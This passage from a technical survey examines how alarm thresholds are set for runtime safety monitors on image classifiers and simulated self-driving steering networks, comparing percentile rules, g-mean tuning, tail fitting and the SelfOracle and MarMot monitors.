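| MNIST | Normal | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 9% | 22% |
| MNIST | Corrupted | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 38% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 12% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 12% | 50% |
| Traffic signs | Normal | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 10% | 12% |
| Traffic signs | Corrupted | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 14% | 10% |
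| ImageNet | Normal | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 10% | 49% |
| ImageNet | Corrupted | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 19% | 27% |

The last two columns are calculated from the rounded figures in the others, so they are approximate. The miss rate on normal MNIST digits is especially rough because the network makes so few errors on them.

The corrupted MNIST digits show the monitor's benefit and drawback most clearly. The network alone misclassifies 26 out of 100 such digits. The monitor lets 48 digits through, and the network misclassifies only about two of these. The other 52 raise an alarm, including about 28 of the 74 digits that the network classifies correctly. The false alarm rate is therefore 38%, almost four times the tolerated rate.

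The tolerated rate did not apply to inputs like these, and corruption evidently raised the scores of many digits that the network could still classify correctly. Some engineers would be glad to reject those digits too, but a system that rejects half its inputs needs a fallback that can handle them.

With a stricter tolerated rate of 0.01, the same monitor accepts 82% of the corrupted digits, and the classifier is right on 84% of those. The monitor misses about half of the classifier's errors. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, accuracy rises only from 50% to 61%, and the monitor misses roughly 60% of the errors.

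CIFAR-10 is a weaker test because the corruptions hardly affected the network. Its accuracy was 82% with or without them, and the monitor behaved almost identically in both cases. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the threshold works in unfamiliar conditions, but they do show that a monitor with a 10% tolerance can miss nearly half of a model's errors on familiar images.

The scores also differed on corrupted images. With the same 10% tolerance on MNIST, they accepted between 42% and 65% of the corrupted digits in the study, and both extremes came from the same ensembles. The disagreement measure based on entropy accepted the fewest, with 98% accuracy on those digits. The variation ratio, which is the share of networks that vote against the winning class, accepted the most, with 91% accuracy.

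The variation ratio also has only about 20 possible values with 20 networks, so many images tie and the threshold can't be set precisely at the desired percentile. The ensemble's variation ratio accepted 95% of normal MNIST digits, while the other scores accepted about 88%. Weiss and Tonella found that 20 networks or dropout runs were enough for most scores, but the variation ratio may need many more.

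### Is any monitor better than none?

Weiss and Tonella conclude that using any monitor is better than using none, since accuracy on accepted images was at least as high as before with every monitor they tested. The extended version of the study, *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), makes this its first guideline. Its new run on corrupted MNIST gave nearly the same result, with accuracy rising from 0.76 to 0.96 and 49% of the digits accepted.

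Their own combined score instead favors removing the monitor. A system without a monitor accepts every input, so its score on the corrupted digits in the table would be 2 / (1/0.74 + 1/1), or 0.85. With the monitor, the score is 0.64 at a tolerated rate of 0.1 and 0.83 at a rate of 0.01.

The reason is that the score treats a refused input as being about as bad as a wrong answer, which makes little sense for a safety monitor. Weiss and Tonella also give a weighted version. With A for the accuracy on accepted images and R for the share accepted, it is

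S = (1 + β²) × A × R / (β² × A + R)

A β below 1 gives more weight to accuracy. With β = 0.25, the monitor with the 10% tolerance scores 0.91, the one with the 1% tolerance scores 0.84, and the classifier without a monitor scores 0.75. So the best threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a refusal, and false alarms in the validation set don't measure that.

In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021), Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues found that three monitors were no more accurate than one that raised alarms at random. The monitors used a network's inputs, internal activity or outputs. The 79 test sets covered new classes, noise, severe sensor failures, shifts in image conditions and adversarial attacks, and none of this data had been used to build the monitors. Weiss and Tonella's more favourable result is compatible with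 this one, because they tested different monitors and only on corrupted images. But the 2021 result is a reason not to assume that a given monitor will help against a given threat.

Percentile thresholds are still commonly recommended. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) suggests using the 95% or 99% quantile of validation scores as a simple guideline. For tasks with a fixed limit on acceptable error, such as a measurement that must be right to within a millimetre, it also describes using that limit as the threshold. This works because the paper's uncertainty score is a lower bound on the prediction error. If the bound holds, every alarm is justified, but the threshold can still miss errors above the limit because the true error can be well above the bound.

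### Tuning on labelled errors

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues tested whether examples of threats are as unhelpful as Weiss and Tonella's argument suggests. They built 24 monitors from three image collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house numbers), two network designs and four scores. One score was the maximum softmax probability, and another, energy, combined all the network's raw outputs. The other two used the network's internal features. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class centre, allowing for how widely features normally spread, and Outside-the-Box checks whether the features fall outside the ranges seen in training.

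Each monitor faced nine threats, one at a time. Three were collections of images from unknown classes, and three were familiar images that the researchers had brightened, pixelated or blurred. The last three were adversarial attacks. For every combination of monitor and threat, Dang and colleagues chose a threshold on four different tuning sets:

- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat in the test
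- familiar images and examples of the other eight threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats

The test set was always the same, a mixture of fresh familiar images and fresh examples of the one threat.

To choose a threshold, they sorted the scores in the tuning set, tried a cut-off at every position, and kept the one that did best on a chosen measure. They began with F1, a popular measure in machine learning. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of rejected answers that were wrong) and recall (the share of wrong answers rejected, or 1 minus the miss rate):

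F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In 116 of 864 runs, the threshold with the best F1 was so low that the monitor rejected every image in the test set, which made it useless. The tuning sets with many threats contained mostly wrong answers, and F1 doesn't count right answers that the monitor accepts. If 80% of the answers in a tuning set are wrong, a monitor that rejects everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.8, which gives an F1 of 0.89. A monitor that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones may not score higher.

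Dang and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to repeat examples from the smaller group, right or wrong, until the two were less unequal in size, and then tune by F1 as before. The other was to replace F1 with the g-mean, the geometric mean of recall and specificity. Specificity is the share of right answers accepted, so in terms of the two error rates:

g-mean = √((1 − miss rate) × (1 − false alarm rate))

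The g-mean is 0 if the threshold rejects every input, because the false alarm rate is then 1, or if it accepts every input, because the miss rate is then 1. The proportion of wrong answers in the tuning set doesn't directly affect the g-mean, because each rate is calculated from either the right answers or the wrong ones. In the paper's comparison, F1 with repeated examples generally gave fewer misses than the g-mean but more false alarms.

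### How much knowledge of the threat helps

Examples of the actual threat helped most, regardless of the measure used to choose the threshold. This is unsurprising, since the tuning set then closely resembled the test set. Published results may therefore be too optimistic if researchers tuned their monitors on the same threats they used for testing. Dang and colleagues conclude that engineers can't expect similar performance when the threat is unknown.

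Examples of other threats were a poor substitute. With the g-mean, adding them to the familiar images made the monitors worse. With F1 it helped, but mainly because F1 did badly on familiar images alone. Dang and colleagues then compared familiar images with the g-mean against a mixture of other threats with F1, the better option from each side. The familiar images did better when measured by the g-mean, and there was no significant difference when measured by F1. The F1 result is more persuasive, because the mixed threats were tuned for F1 and still did no better.

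Adding the actual threat to a tuning set that already contained the eight others made no detectable difference, because its examples were too few relative to the rest to move the threshold much. So a designer who has identified a likely threat through a safety analysis should tune only on familiar images and examples of that threat, even if other difficult images are available.

These findings partly support Weiss and Tonella's argument. Known threats were bad stand-ins for unknown ones, but a designer without any threat examples can use the model's errors on familiar images as well as the false alarm rate. Tuning on those errors worked better than adding generic threats.

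Dang and colleagues also compared the g-mean threshold with the usual 95% rule, which they applied by accepting 95% of the right answers in the tuning set. The 95% rule had worse recall, F1 and g-mean, but better precision and specificity, so it raised fewer false alarms and missed more errors. The reported p-value for the difference in recall, 3 × 10⁻³⁷, is about as small as their statistical test can give with 216 pairs of monitor and threat, so the g-mean threshold must have caught more errors in practically every pair.

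The p-values don't show how large the differences were, and the 216 pairs are not independent because they share the same networks and images. A more basic limitation is that the comparison uses the g-mean, which gives the miss rate and the false alarm rate equal weight, however rarely the model is wrong. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of its inputs, and a lower threshold reduces the miss rate from 50% to 30% while raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 25%. The g-mean rises from 0.69 to 0.72. Out of 10,000 inputs, the monitor catches 20 more wrong answers and rejects 1,980 more right ones. That may be acceptable if a doctor can check each rejected scan in a minute, but not if a car has to pull over at every alarm.

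The g-mean also needs labels, because the designer has to know which answers in the tuning set were wrong. A plain percentile over all held-out images needs no labels. Weiss and Tonella's version does need them, but a few undetected errors in the calibration set would do it little harm, whereas the g-mean depends as much on the errors as on the correct answers. Tuning on errors therefore becomes less reliable as the model improves and makes fewer of them. Dang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers were right on 92% or 93% of test images, so a tuning set of 5,000 familiar images would contain 350 to 400 errors, compared with about five for a classifier with 99.9% accuracy.

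*Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) applies the same approach to arc welding, outside image benchmarks. It sets the threshold where the uncertainty scores best separate the model's correct predictions from its errors on validation data. The method makes the rough assumption that correctly classified samples are familiar and misclassified ones may be unfamiliar.

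### Altered images as normal data or as threats

Engineers often have no real examples of the threat, but they can easily make altered copies of the images they have, for example by blurring or darkening them. These augmented images can be used to set the threshold in two ways, which can move it in opposite directions.

If the model is meant to cope with some blur, blurred copies of images belong in the calibration set as normal inputs. They tend to have higher uncertainty scores than the originals, so including them raises the percentile threshold, and the monitor raises fewer alarms on slightly blurred images. If blur represents a threat, the model's wrong answers on the blurred copies serve as examples of the errors a tuned threshold should catch. Including these examples usually lowers the threshold, because altered images often lead to errors with only moderately high uncertainty scores.

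The following invented scores come from ten held-out images and a blurred copy of each.

| Images | Scores where the network is right | Scores where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.14, 0.30 | 0.22, 0.45 |
| Blurred copies | 0.06, 0.09, 0.24 | 0.11, 0.12, 0.16, 0.25, 0.35, 0.42, 0.60 |

Suppose the designer sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the scores on normal data, regardless of whether the classifier's answers are right. For the ten originals, that is the ninth smallest score, 0.30. If the designer also counts the blurred copies as normal data, the 90th percentile is the 18th smallest of 20 scores, and the threshold rises to 0.42.

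Suppose the designer tunes the threshold by the g-mean. On the originals alone, the best threshold is 0.14, which catches both errors with one false alarm among eight right answers, for a g-mean of 0.94. On all 20 images, 0.14 would miss the two blurred copies that the network gets wrong with uncertainties of 0.11 and 0.12, and the g-mean would be 0.80. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 catches all nine errors, with three false alarms among 11 right answers, and raises the g-mean to 0.85.

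On these 20 images, one designer's threshold of 0.42 raises two alarms and misses seven of the nine errors, while the other's threshold of 0.10 raises 12 alarms and misses none.

Stand-ins for threats can raise a tuned threshold as well as lower it. Suppose the designer brightens the originals instead of blurring them, and the network still gets every copy right, with scores of 0.12, 0.16, 0.18, 0.20, 0.21, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28, 0.32 and 0.35. Nine of these copies would be false alarms at the old threshold of 0.14, so the best g-mean threshold rises to 0.21. The direction of the change depends on whether the alteration mostly adds wrong answers with low scores or right answers with high ones.

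An example from Dang and colleagues shows both effects. The monitor used the Mahalanobis score on CIFAR-10 images, and the threat was FGSM, an attack that shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. The score's AUROC was 0.848 in every case, so only the threshold differed.

| Tuning set | Miss rate, tuned by F1 | False alarm rate, tuned by F1 | Miss rate, tuned by g-mean | False alarm rate, tuned by g-mean |
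|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images only | 3% | 45% | 9% | 32% |
| Familiar images and FGSM | 9% | 32% | 12% | 29% |
| Familiar images and the other eight threats | 6% | 35% | 39% | 16% |

The eight other threats ranged from barely visible changes that fooled the network to obvious changes that it handled well, so many wrong answers had low scores and many right answers had high scores. F1 emphasizes catching errors, so tuning with it on these threats lowered the threshold somewhat below the one tuned on FGSM itself. The g-mean gives more weight to the high-scoring right answers, so tuning with it put the threshold much too high and more than tripled the miss rate. Dang and colleagues chose this case because the strategies differed so much, so the typical effect is smaller. They also note that tuning on familiar images alone worked unusually well here, probably because FGSM images look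 so much like the originals.

Even the best of these thresholds rejected more than a quarter of the right answers, although the AUROC looks respectable.

Deciding which alterations count as harmless requires a judgment about the whole system. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* uses the concept of an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work. For an aircraft's runway detector, engineers can express part of this domain as limits on image properties such as brightness and contrast. Copies within the limits are candidates for the calibration set, and copies outside them are candidates for threat examples. The limits don't guarantee that the network works well throughout the domain, so the designer should still check its accuracy on the copies before treating them as normal. In the invented example, the network misread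 seven of the ten blurred copies, so treating those seven as normal would make the monitor accept errors.

### Choosing stand-ins for the unknown

Artificial threats can also affect the score itself. Many detectors have settings, such as the level at which they clip unusually large values inside the network, that researchers usually tune on a collection of unfamiliar images. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of collection could change detectors' results enough to alter their ranking.

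They compared three substitutes for real unfamiliar images: random noise, familiar images with small adversarial changes, and images from classes left out of training. The third is their own proposal. It requires retraining the network for each choice of left-out classes, up to 50 times for CIFAR-10.

Tuning on noise images sometimes worked very badly. For a detector with seven settings and a CIFAR-100 classifier, it gave an AUROC of 0.52 for recognising handwritten digits as unfamiliar, barely better than chance. Tuning on adversarial changes gave 0.77, and on left-out classes 0.79. Mondal and colleagues suggest that detectors with many settings can fit the peculiarities of the noise. But a detector with a single setting, which scores images by their distances to the nearest training images, also did poorly on plant photographs after tuning on noise, with an AUROC of 0.64 compared with 0.86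 for either alternative. No substitute was consistently best across detectors, although left-out classes had the clearest advantage for those with the most settings.

The experiments tuned settings for the highest AUROC and did not select an alarm threshold. Still, left-out classes seem a sensible choice for a designer who expects objects of unknown classes, because they at least pose the same kind of problem. They would be much less relevant to fog or a failing camera.

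### Changing the threshold after deployment

Both of the main experiments set the threshold once and keep it. Object detectors, which find and label things in an image, often do the same with a confidence threshold for each class, discarding possible objects that score below it. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two studies that tuned such thresholds on familiar validation images and then used them in changed conditions. Neither approach guarantees a miss rate after the change. In one study, most of the detector's errors on new driving images were missed objects. The other found that recalibration could improve the confidence scores in fog, although the fog still made the detector less accurate.

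*Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks* therefore suggests letting engineers change the threshold in production. In one of its examples, a wildlife camera runs a small network and sends an image to a larger remote one if the small network is too uncertain. If the larger network is also too uncertain, park staff get a warning. The larger network might be able to identify a deer in fog, but mud on the lens needs a person. A false alarm at the first threshold costs one remote request, while a false alarm at the second takes up staff time. The two thresholds can therefore be set at different percentiles, and both may need to change if prices or conditions do.

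An obvious way to automate such changes is to recompute the percentile from the inputs that arrive in use. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) shows why something like this is needed. Across 96 combinations of data and model, covering images, text and documents, thresholds with a 10% target gave an average false alarm rate of 19.4% when set on training data and 10.0% when set on held-out test data. The paper also shows that recomputing has a limit, because the inputs to a deployed system are unlabelled and may include ones that the monitor should reject. Counting those as normal raises the percentile.

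Balachandran's solution is to flag a smaller share of the incoming inputs. Suppose the target false alarm rate is again 10% and at most 5% of inputs are unfamiliar. The monitor then flags no more than 9.5% of all inputs. Even if every flagged input were normal, the false alarm rate would be at most 9.5 out of 95, or 10%. The full method estimates the share of unfamiliar inputs without labels and adds a margin for sampling error. In the cases where the old threshold had failed, it brought the average false alarm rate down to 4.2%. But it also caught fewer unfamiliar inputs, in the median case about two-thirds as many as a threshold set with full knowledge of the labels.

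Some of this loss is unavoidable. Balachandran compares two situations in which the monitor sees exactly the same mixture of scores. In one, every input is normal, but conditions have changed and high scores have become more common. In the other, the extra high scores come from unfamiliar inputs whose scores are distributed like the top 10% of normal ones. Without labels, no method can distinguish the two, so it has to raise the same alarms in both. Let a be the tolerated false alarm rate and q the share of unfamiliar inputs in the second situation. A method that keeps to a in the first situation can catch at most this share of the unfamiliar inputs in the second:

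a / (q + a(1 − q))

With a = 0.10 and q = 0.05, the limit is 69%, so the miss rate is at least 31%. Inputs that differ more clearly from normal ones are easier to catch. For the others, the designer has to obtain some labels, accept the misses, or allow more false alarms.

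## A simulated car that meets weather it was not trained on

A steering network outputs an angle rather than a label that is right or wrong, and a slightly wrong angle does no harm if the next one corrects it. The errors that matter are those that make the car crash or leave the road some seconds later. SelfOracle is a monitor meant to raise an alarm before that happens. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) tested it in a driving simulator with steering networks trained only on sunny roads. Weiss and Tonella co-wrote the paper, but SelfOracle's threshold is set by fitting a curve to the scores instead of sorting and counting them.

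### From sunny laps to a threshold

The score comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. An autoencoder that has trained only on sunny driving should rebuild sunny roads well and rainy ones badly. Its reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the N pixel values of the original, xᵢ, and those of the copy, x′ᵢ:

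e = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

This calculation doesn't use the steering network. Stocco and colleagues use the error as a stand-in for the steering network's confidence, but it measures how unfamiliar the image is. A network that steers well in fog and one that steers badly get the same score for the same foggy image. The advantage is that engineers can add the monitor to any camera-driven car without changing the steering network.

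The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the autoencoder on the sunny training images and record the errors.
2. Fit a gamma distribution to them. This is a skewed curve for positive numbers, with a shape α and a rate β.
3. Choose a tolerated false alarm rate ε and set the threshold at θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε), where F(x) is the share of the fitted curve that lies below x.
4. While the car drives, average the errors of the last few frames and raise the alarm if the average exceeds θ.

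Step 2 uses maximum likelihood, which picks the α and β that make the recorded errors most probable. For a gamma distribution they satisfy

ln α − ψ(α) = ln(mean of e) − mean of ln(e)

β = α / (mean of e)

where ψ is the derivative of ln Γ, the logarithm of the gamma function. The first equation has no closed solution, but Newton's method solves it in a few rounds.

In the paper's example, the fit gives a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the mean error is 15/392, or 0.038. The threshold is about 0.056 at the 95th percentile and 0.065 at the 99th.

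Stocco and colleagues chose the gamma curve because the error is a sum of squares. If the errors of an image's N pixel values were independent and followed bell curves of equal width, their average square would follow a gamma distribution with shape N/2, which would be in the thousands. The fitted shape is 15, the value that 30 independent errors would produce, so the errors of different pixels are evidently correlated. The gamma curve is therefore justified less by the theory than by how well it matches the histogram of errors, and in the example the match looks good.

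### What a fitted curve gains and risks

In the published version of their paper, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020) explain why they fitted a curve to the errors instead of counting how many exceeded a proposed threshold. High errors are rare in normal driving, and if no recorded error lies above the threshold, counting gives an estimated false alarm rate of zero, which is certainly too low. A fitted curve never reaches zero, so it can give a threshold for a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 even when the data contain only a few thousand frames.

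The drawback is that the far tail depends on the choice of curve, which is hard to check against the data there. Suppose the errors followed a lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve) with the same mean and standard deviation as the gamma curve in the example. The two histograms would look much alike. The table shows the false alarm rates that the gamma thresholds would then produce for single frames without smoothing.

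| Tolerated rate | Gamma threshold | Actual rate if the errors are lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 0.065 | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.076 | 0.23% |
| 0.01% | 0.086 | 0.044% |

Using the wrong curve makes little difference at the 95th percentile, but at a target false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, where the curve is most useful, it causes the monitor to raise more than four times as many false alarms as intended.

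SelfOracle's own test did not need the curve. The steering networks' training set had 41,546 images from the centre camera, and in a set of that size about 415 errors lie above the 99th percentile, enough to set the threshold by counting. Stocco and colleagues report results only for tolerated false-alarm rates of 5% and 1%, because the monitor caught almost nothing at lower rates.

Other autoencoder monitors use simpler rules. *Enhancing Rover Mobility Monitoring* (2024), which looks for anomalies in the driving data of the Mars rover Curiosity, sets its threshold at the 99.9th percentile of the errors on its training data. *Anomalous Communications Detection in IoT Networks Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2019) sets the threshold one standard deviation above the mean error on separate validation data. If the errors followed a bell curve, that threshold would flag about 16% of normal inputs.

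### Fitting only the tail

If only the tail matters, an engineer can fit a curve to the tail alone. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare high values, shows that for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high cut-off approximately follow the generalized Pareto family of curves, whatever the rest of the scores look like. *Bayesian Anomaly Detection Using Extreme Value Theory* (2019) describes fitting the tail this way as more robust than the older approach of fitting a curve to the maxima of many samples.

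*LSTM-Based Anomaly Detection* (2019) outlines the method, called peaks over threshold. The engineer picks a starting cut-off t, subtracts it from every score above it, and fits a shape γ and a scale σ to the excesses by maximum likelihood. If n is the number of scores, Nₜ the number above t, and q the tolerated false alarm rate, the alarm threshold is

θ = t + (σ/γ) × ((q × n / Nₜ)^(−γ) − 1)

In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 scores lie above a cut-off of 0.060, the scale is 0.004, and the tolerated rate is one in 10,000. The threshold is 0.098 if γ = 0.2, which gives a heavy tail, and 0.073 if γ = −0.2, which gives the scores an upper limit. As γ approaches 0, the threshold approaches 0.081. A gamma curve assumes γ = 0 in the far tail, whereas peaks over threshold estimates γ from the data. But that estimate uses only 200 scores, and an error in γ changes the threshold considerably.

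The starting cut-off is also a compromise. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) notes that a high cut-off leaves too few excesses for a stable fit, while a low one includes ordinary scores that don't follow the tail curve. Sometimes the fit fails outright, as it did for some of the detectors in *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024). The method works with image autoencoders in principle, and *C2AE* (2019) fits this kind of tail to reconstruction errors to recognise images of unknown classes. But SelfOracle's results don't suggest that a better tail fit would have helped much, since its useful thresholds were at the 95th and 99th percentiles.

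### Why one frame should not raise the alarm

The simulator ran at 10 to 12 frames a second, so even a low false alarm rate per frame adds up. At 10 frames a second, if the frames are independent, a 1% rate means a false alarm every ten seconds on average, and a 5% rate means one every two seconds. Drivers would not tolerate either rate. In practice, consecutive frames are very similar, so the alarms would come in bursts with longer gaps between them, but a brief glitch in one frame could still stop the car.

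SelfOracle reduces false alarms from single odd frames by averaging the last k errors with equal weight. Suppose k is 10, normal errors are around 0.038, and the threshold is 0.065. One odd frame among nine normal ones then raises the alarm only if its error is above about 0.31, eight times the normal level. Averaging also delays the alarm when conditions really change. If the car drives into heavy rain and the error jumps to 0.080 and stays there, the average doesn't cross the threshold until the seventh rainy frame. At ten frames a second, that takes 0.7 seconds, in which a car at the simulator's top speed of 30 miles an hour travels more than nine metres.

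*An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (Maguire, Ketz and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that predicts its autoencoder's errors so that it can raise the alarm sooner. The simulated car meets obstacles the autoencoder has never seen, such as a vending machine in the road. The monitor fits a quadratic curve to the last 15 errors, extends it seven frames ahead, and raises the alarm if at least the last three predicted errors are over the threshold. Requiring three gives some protection against a noisy extrapolation. At about 20 km/h, the alarm still came only about eight metres from the obstacle on average, which leaves less than a second and a half to react. The emergency manoeuvre avoided the collision in 71% of runs.

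Maguire and colleagues set their thresholds by eye, at values from 29 to 38 depending on the stretch of road. For one stretch, they also fitted a Burr distribution, whose 99.5th percentile was 35.65. Their hand-set threshold there was 35, roughly the 99.3rd percentile of the same distribution. More importantly, the range of thresholds shows that what counts as a normal error depends on where the car is, so a single threshold for a whole city would be too high on some streets and too low on others.

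### Rain, snow, fog and darkness

Stocco and colleagues ran 72 simulations, one for every combination of three steering networks, three tracks and eight conditions. The networks were Epoch, Chauffeur and Nvidia's DAVE-2. The conditions were sunshine, a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle combined with each kind of weather. Light and weather changed gradually over 60 seconds, so each part of a track appeared in many different states. A simulation counted a failure whenever the car crashed or left the road.

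To score the monitor, the researchers divided the recordings into windows of 30 frames, about three seconds each. The monitor should raise an alarm in a window if a failure occurs 50 frames after the window ends. An alarm during those 50 frames, which last more than four seconds, counts as too late. The remaining windows count as normal, except for those in a recovery period after each failure, which are left out. An alarm in a normal window is false even in a snowstorm, as long as the car was coping. The monitor is therefore judged on how well it predicts failures, although its score measures how unfamiliar the input is.

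In the DAVE-2 results below, the first five rows are versions of SelfOracle that use different networks to rebuild the image. The variational autoencoder compresses an image into a probability distribution instead of fixed numbers, the convolutional one uses layers designed for images, and the sequence network predicts each frame from earlier ones. DeepRoad, the rival method, compares each image with a sample of training images.

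| Monitor | AUROC | Miss rate, 95th / 99th percentile | False alarms in sunshine, 95th / 99th | False alarms in changed conditions, 95th / 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.90 | 24% / 45% | 4.2% / 0.3% | 13.4% / 5.8% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.89 | 30% / 45% | 5.0% / 0.2% | 12.2% / 6.4% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.89 | 47% / 89% | 4.1% / 1.0% | 7.3% / 1.3% |
| Sequence network | 0.90 | 92% / 96% | 0% / 0% | 0.8% / 0.3% |
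| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.82 | 97% / 100% | 2.4% / 0% | 0.5% / 0% |
| DeepRoad | 0.78 | 67% / 78% | 5.4% / 3.7% | 9.8% / 6.4% |

Raising the variational autoencoder's threshold from the 95th to the 99th percentile cut the share of failures caught from 76% to 55% but almost eliminated false alarms in sunshine. The share of alarms in changed conditions that came before a failure rose only slightly, from a third to 37%.

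The simple autoencoder did nearly as well, and this kind of monitor takes little computing time. *Predicting Safety-Critical Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Autoencoders* (2020), a short summary of the project, gives about 3 milliseconds per prediction for the autoencoders and 45 for DeepRoad.

The false alarm rates in changed conditions look better than they are. Stocco and colleagues assume that an alarm hands control to a safety system, so they drop any false alarm that directly follows another. The convolutional autoencoder raised no alarms at the 99th percentile, so none of its windows were dropped, and its counts show 4,282 normal windows in all. The variational autoencoder's 13.4% false alarm rate at the 95th percentile is a share of only 2,274 windows. If the other 2,008 were repeated alarms, the monitor was sounding in 54% of all normal windows at that threshold,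 and in 31% at the 99th percentile. The repeats may not matter if the car hands over control at the first alarm, but a car that waits for the alarm to stop before driving on would spend about half its time in bad weather stopped on stretches it could have driven.

Across all three steering networks, the variational autoencoder caught 77% of failures at the 95th percentile. The 2019 version of the paper pairs this figure with a 1% false alarm rate in normal conditions, but its own table lists 4.6% for that threshold. It also reports that SelfOracle can predict failures up to six seconds ahead. Stocco and colleagues are rightly cautious about this claim, because the weather on their tracks was abnormal almost all the time. An alarm six seconds before a crash may have been triggered by the rain in general rather than by anything that led to the crash.

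### When the same rule catches nothing

The convolutional autoencoder warned of six of the 196 failures at the 95th percentile and none at the 99th. It flagged 2.4% of windows in sunshine but 0.5% of the normal windows in changed conditions, so by its measure the changed conditions were more normal than sunshine. This is plausibly because fog and darkness remove detail, and a plain grey image is easy to reconstruct.

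Its AUROC was still 0.82. The sequence network missed 92% of failures, yet its AUROC was 0.90, as high as any in the table. The errors of these weaker SelfOracle versions did carry information about coming failures, but nearly all of them fell below a threshold set from sunny driving. In *FourStat*, Hadian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test for anomaly scores, which is whether any threshold would catch every event without a false alarm. They add that even if a score passed, an engineer would still need a way to find that threshold in use.

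The sunny false alarm rates are also weaker evidence that the gamma curve fits than Stocco and colleagues suggest. They rely on most rates being close to 5%, but the curve describes the errors of single frames, while the table counts 30-frame windows of smoothed errors. If frames were independent and there were no smoothing, a 5% rate per frame would put at least one alarm in 79% of windows. With smoothing over ten independent frames, there would be practically no alarms. The observed 4.2% lies between these extremes because real frames are correlated. Its closeness to 5% is partly luck, and the same procedure gave the sequence network a rate of zero.

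A better design would smooth the calibration errors in the same way before setting the threshold, and use data not used in training. SelfOracle's curve is fitted to errors on training images, which tend to be lower than errors on new images. The test did not show any harm from this, perhaps because the sunny test laps used the same three tracks as the training laps. Holding out a random tenth of the frames would not have been enough, because each would have been nearly identical to a training frame a tenth of a second away. It would be better to hold out whole laps, or ideally whole roads.

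### The highest score plus a margin

Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, did calibrate on whole laps. Their monitor, MarMot, changes the camera image in a way that should have a known effect on the steering, then checks for that effect. For example, mirroring the image left to right should change the sign of the steering angle. The score is the difference between the expected angle and the network's actual output, so unlike SelfOracle's score, it depends on the steering network.

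The MarMot paper uses the same threshold rule for MarMot and its competitors. Because some of the scores did not fit any standard probability distribution, each threshold is set at 1.1 times the highest score from seven normal laps, after smoothing the scores over ten frames. The paper tests the monitors on a small four-wheeled rover that follows a taped road indoors, and on recordings of DAVE-2 from the same simulator that SelfOracle used.

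The rule is easy to apply, but its false alarm rate is hard to know. If laps are exchangeable, a new lap has a one in eight chance of containing a higher score than any of the seven calibration laps. The 10% margin lowers this chance by an amount that depends on the tail of the score distribution. On the gamma curve from SelfOracle's example, adding 10% to the 99.9th percentile reduces the chance of exceeding it from one in 1,000 to about one in 5,600. On a heavy tail, where the chance of exceeding a score is inversely proportional to the square of that score, the same margin would reduce it only to one in 1,210. A single outlier frame in the calibration laps can also raise the threshold permanently, and the maximum tends to rise as the engineer records more laps.

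Under this rule, SelfOracle's variational autoencoder caught all 65 weather-related failures in the simulator, with false alarms in 17% of normal recordings. Ayerdi and colleagues count a failure as caught if an alarm came at any point before it, going back to the start of the drive or the car's last return to the road, so this is not really an improvement on the 76% above. The false alarm rate is for a long stretch of driving rather than a three-second window. The normal driving also came from the recording used to train the autoencoder, so new laps might well have set off more alarms. Mirroring the image, the best of MarMot's changes, caught 54%.

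The detectors ranked differently on the real rover than in the simulator. Ayerdi and colleagues corrupted the camera images with noise, blur, fog and similar effects until the rover left the road. On the two test circuits, the variational autoencoder caught 9% and 10% of these failures, while the convolutional autoencoder, which had been the worst in both simulator tests, caught 17% and 27%. The mirror test caught 35% and 65%, but it raised false alarms on three normal laps of the second circuit. Many of the corruptions drove the rover off the road within seconds, which left little time for a smoothed score to rise.

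The mirror test also raised alarms under milder corruptions, which the rover drove through without trouble. It did so in half of these recordings on the first circuit and 8% on the second, compared with 8% and 6% for the convolutional autoencoder.

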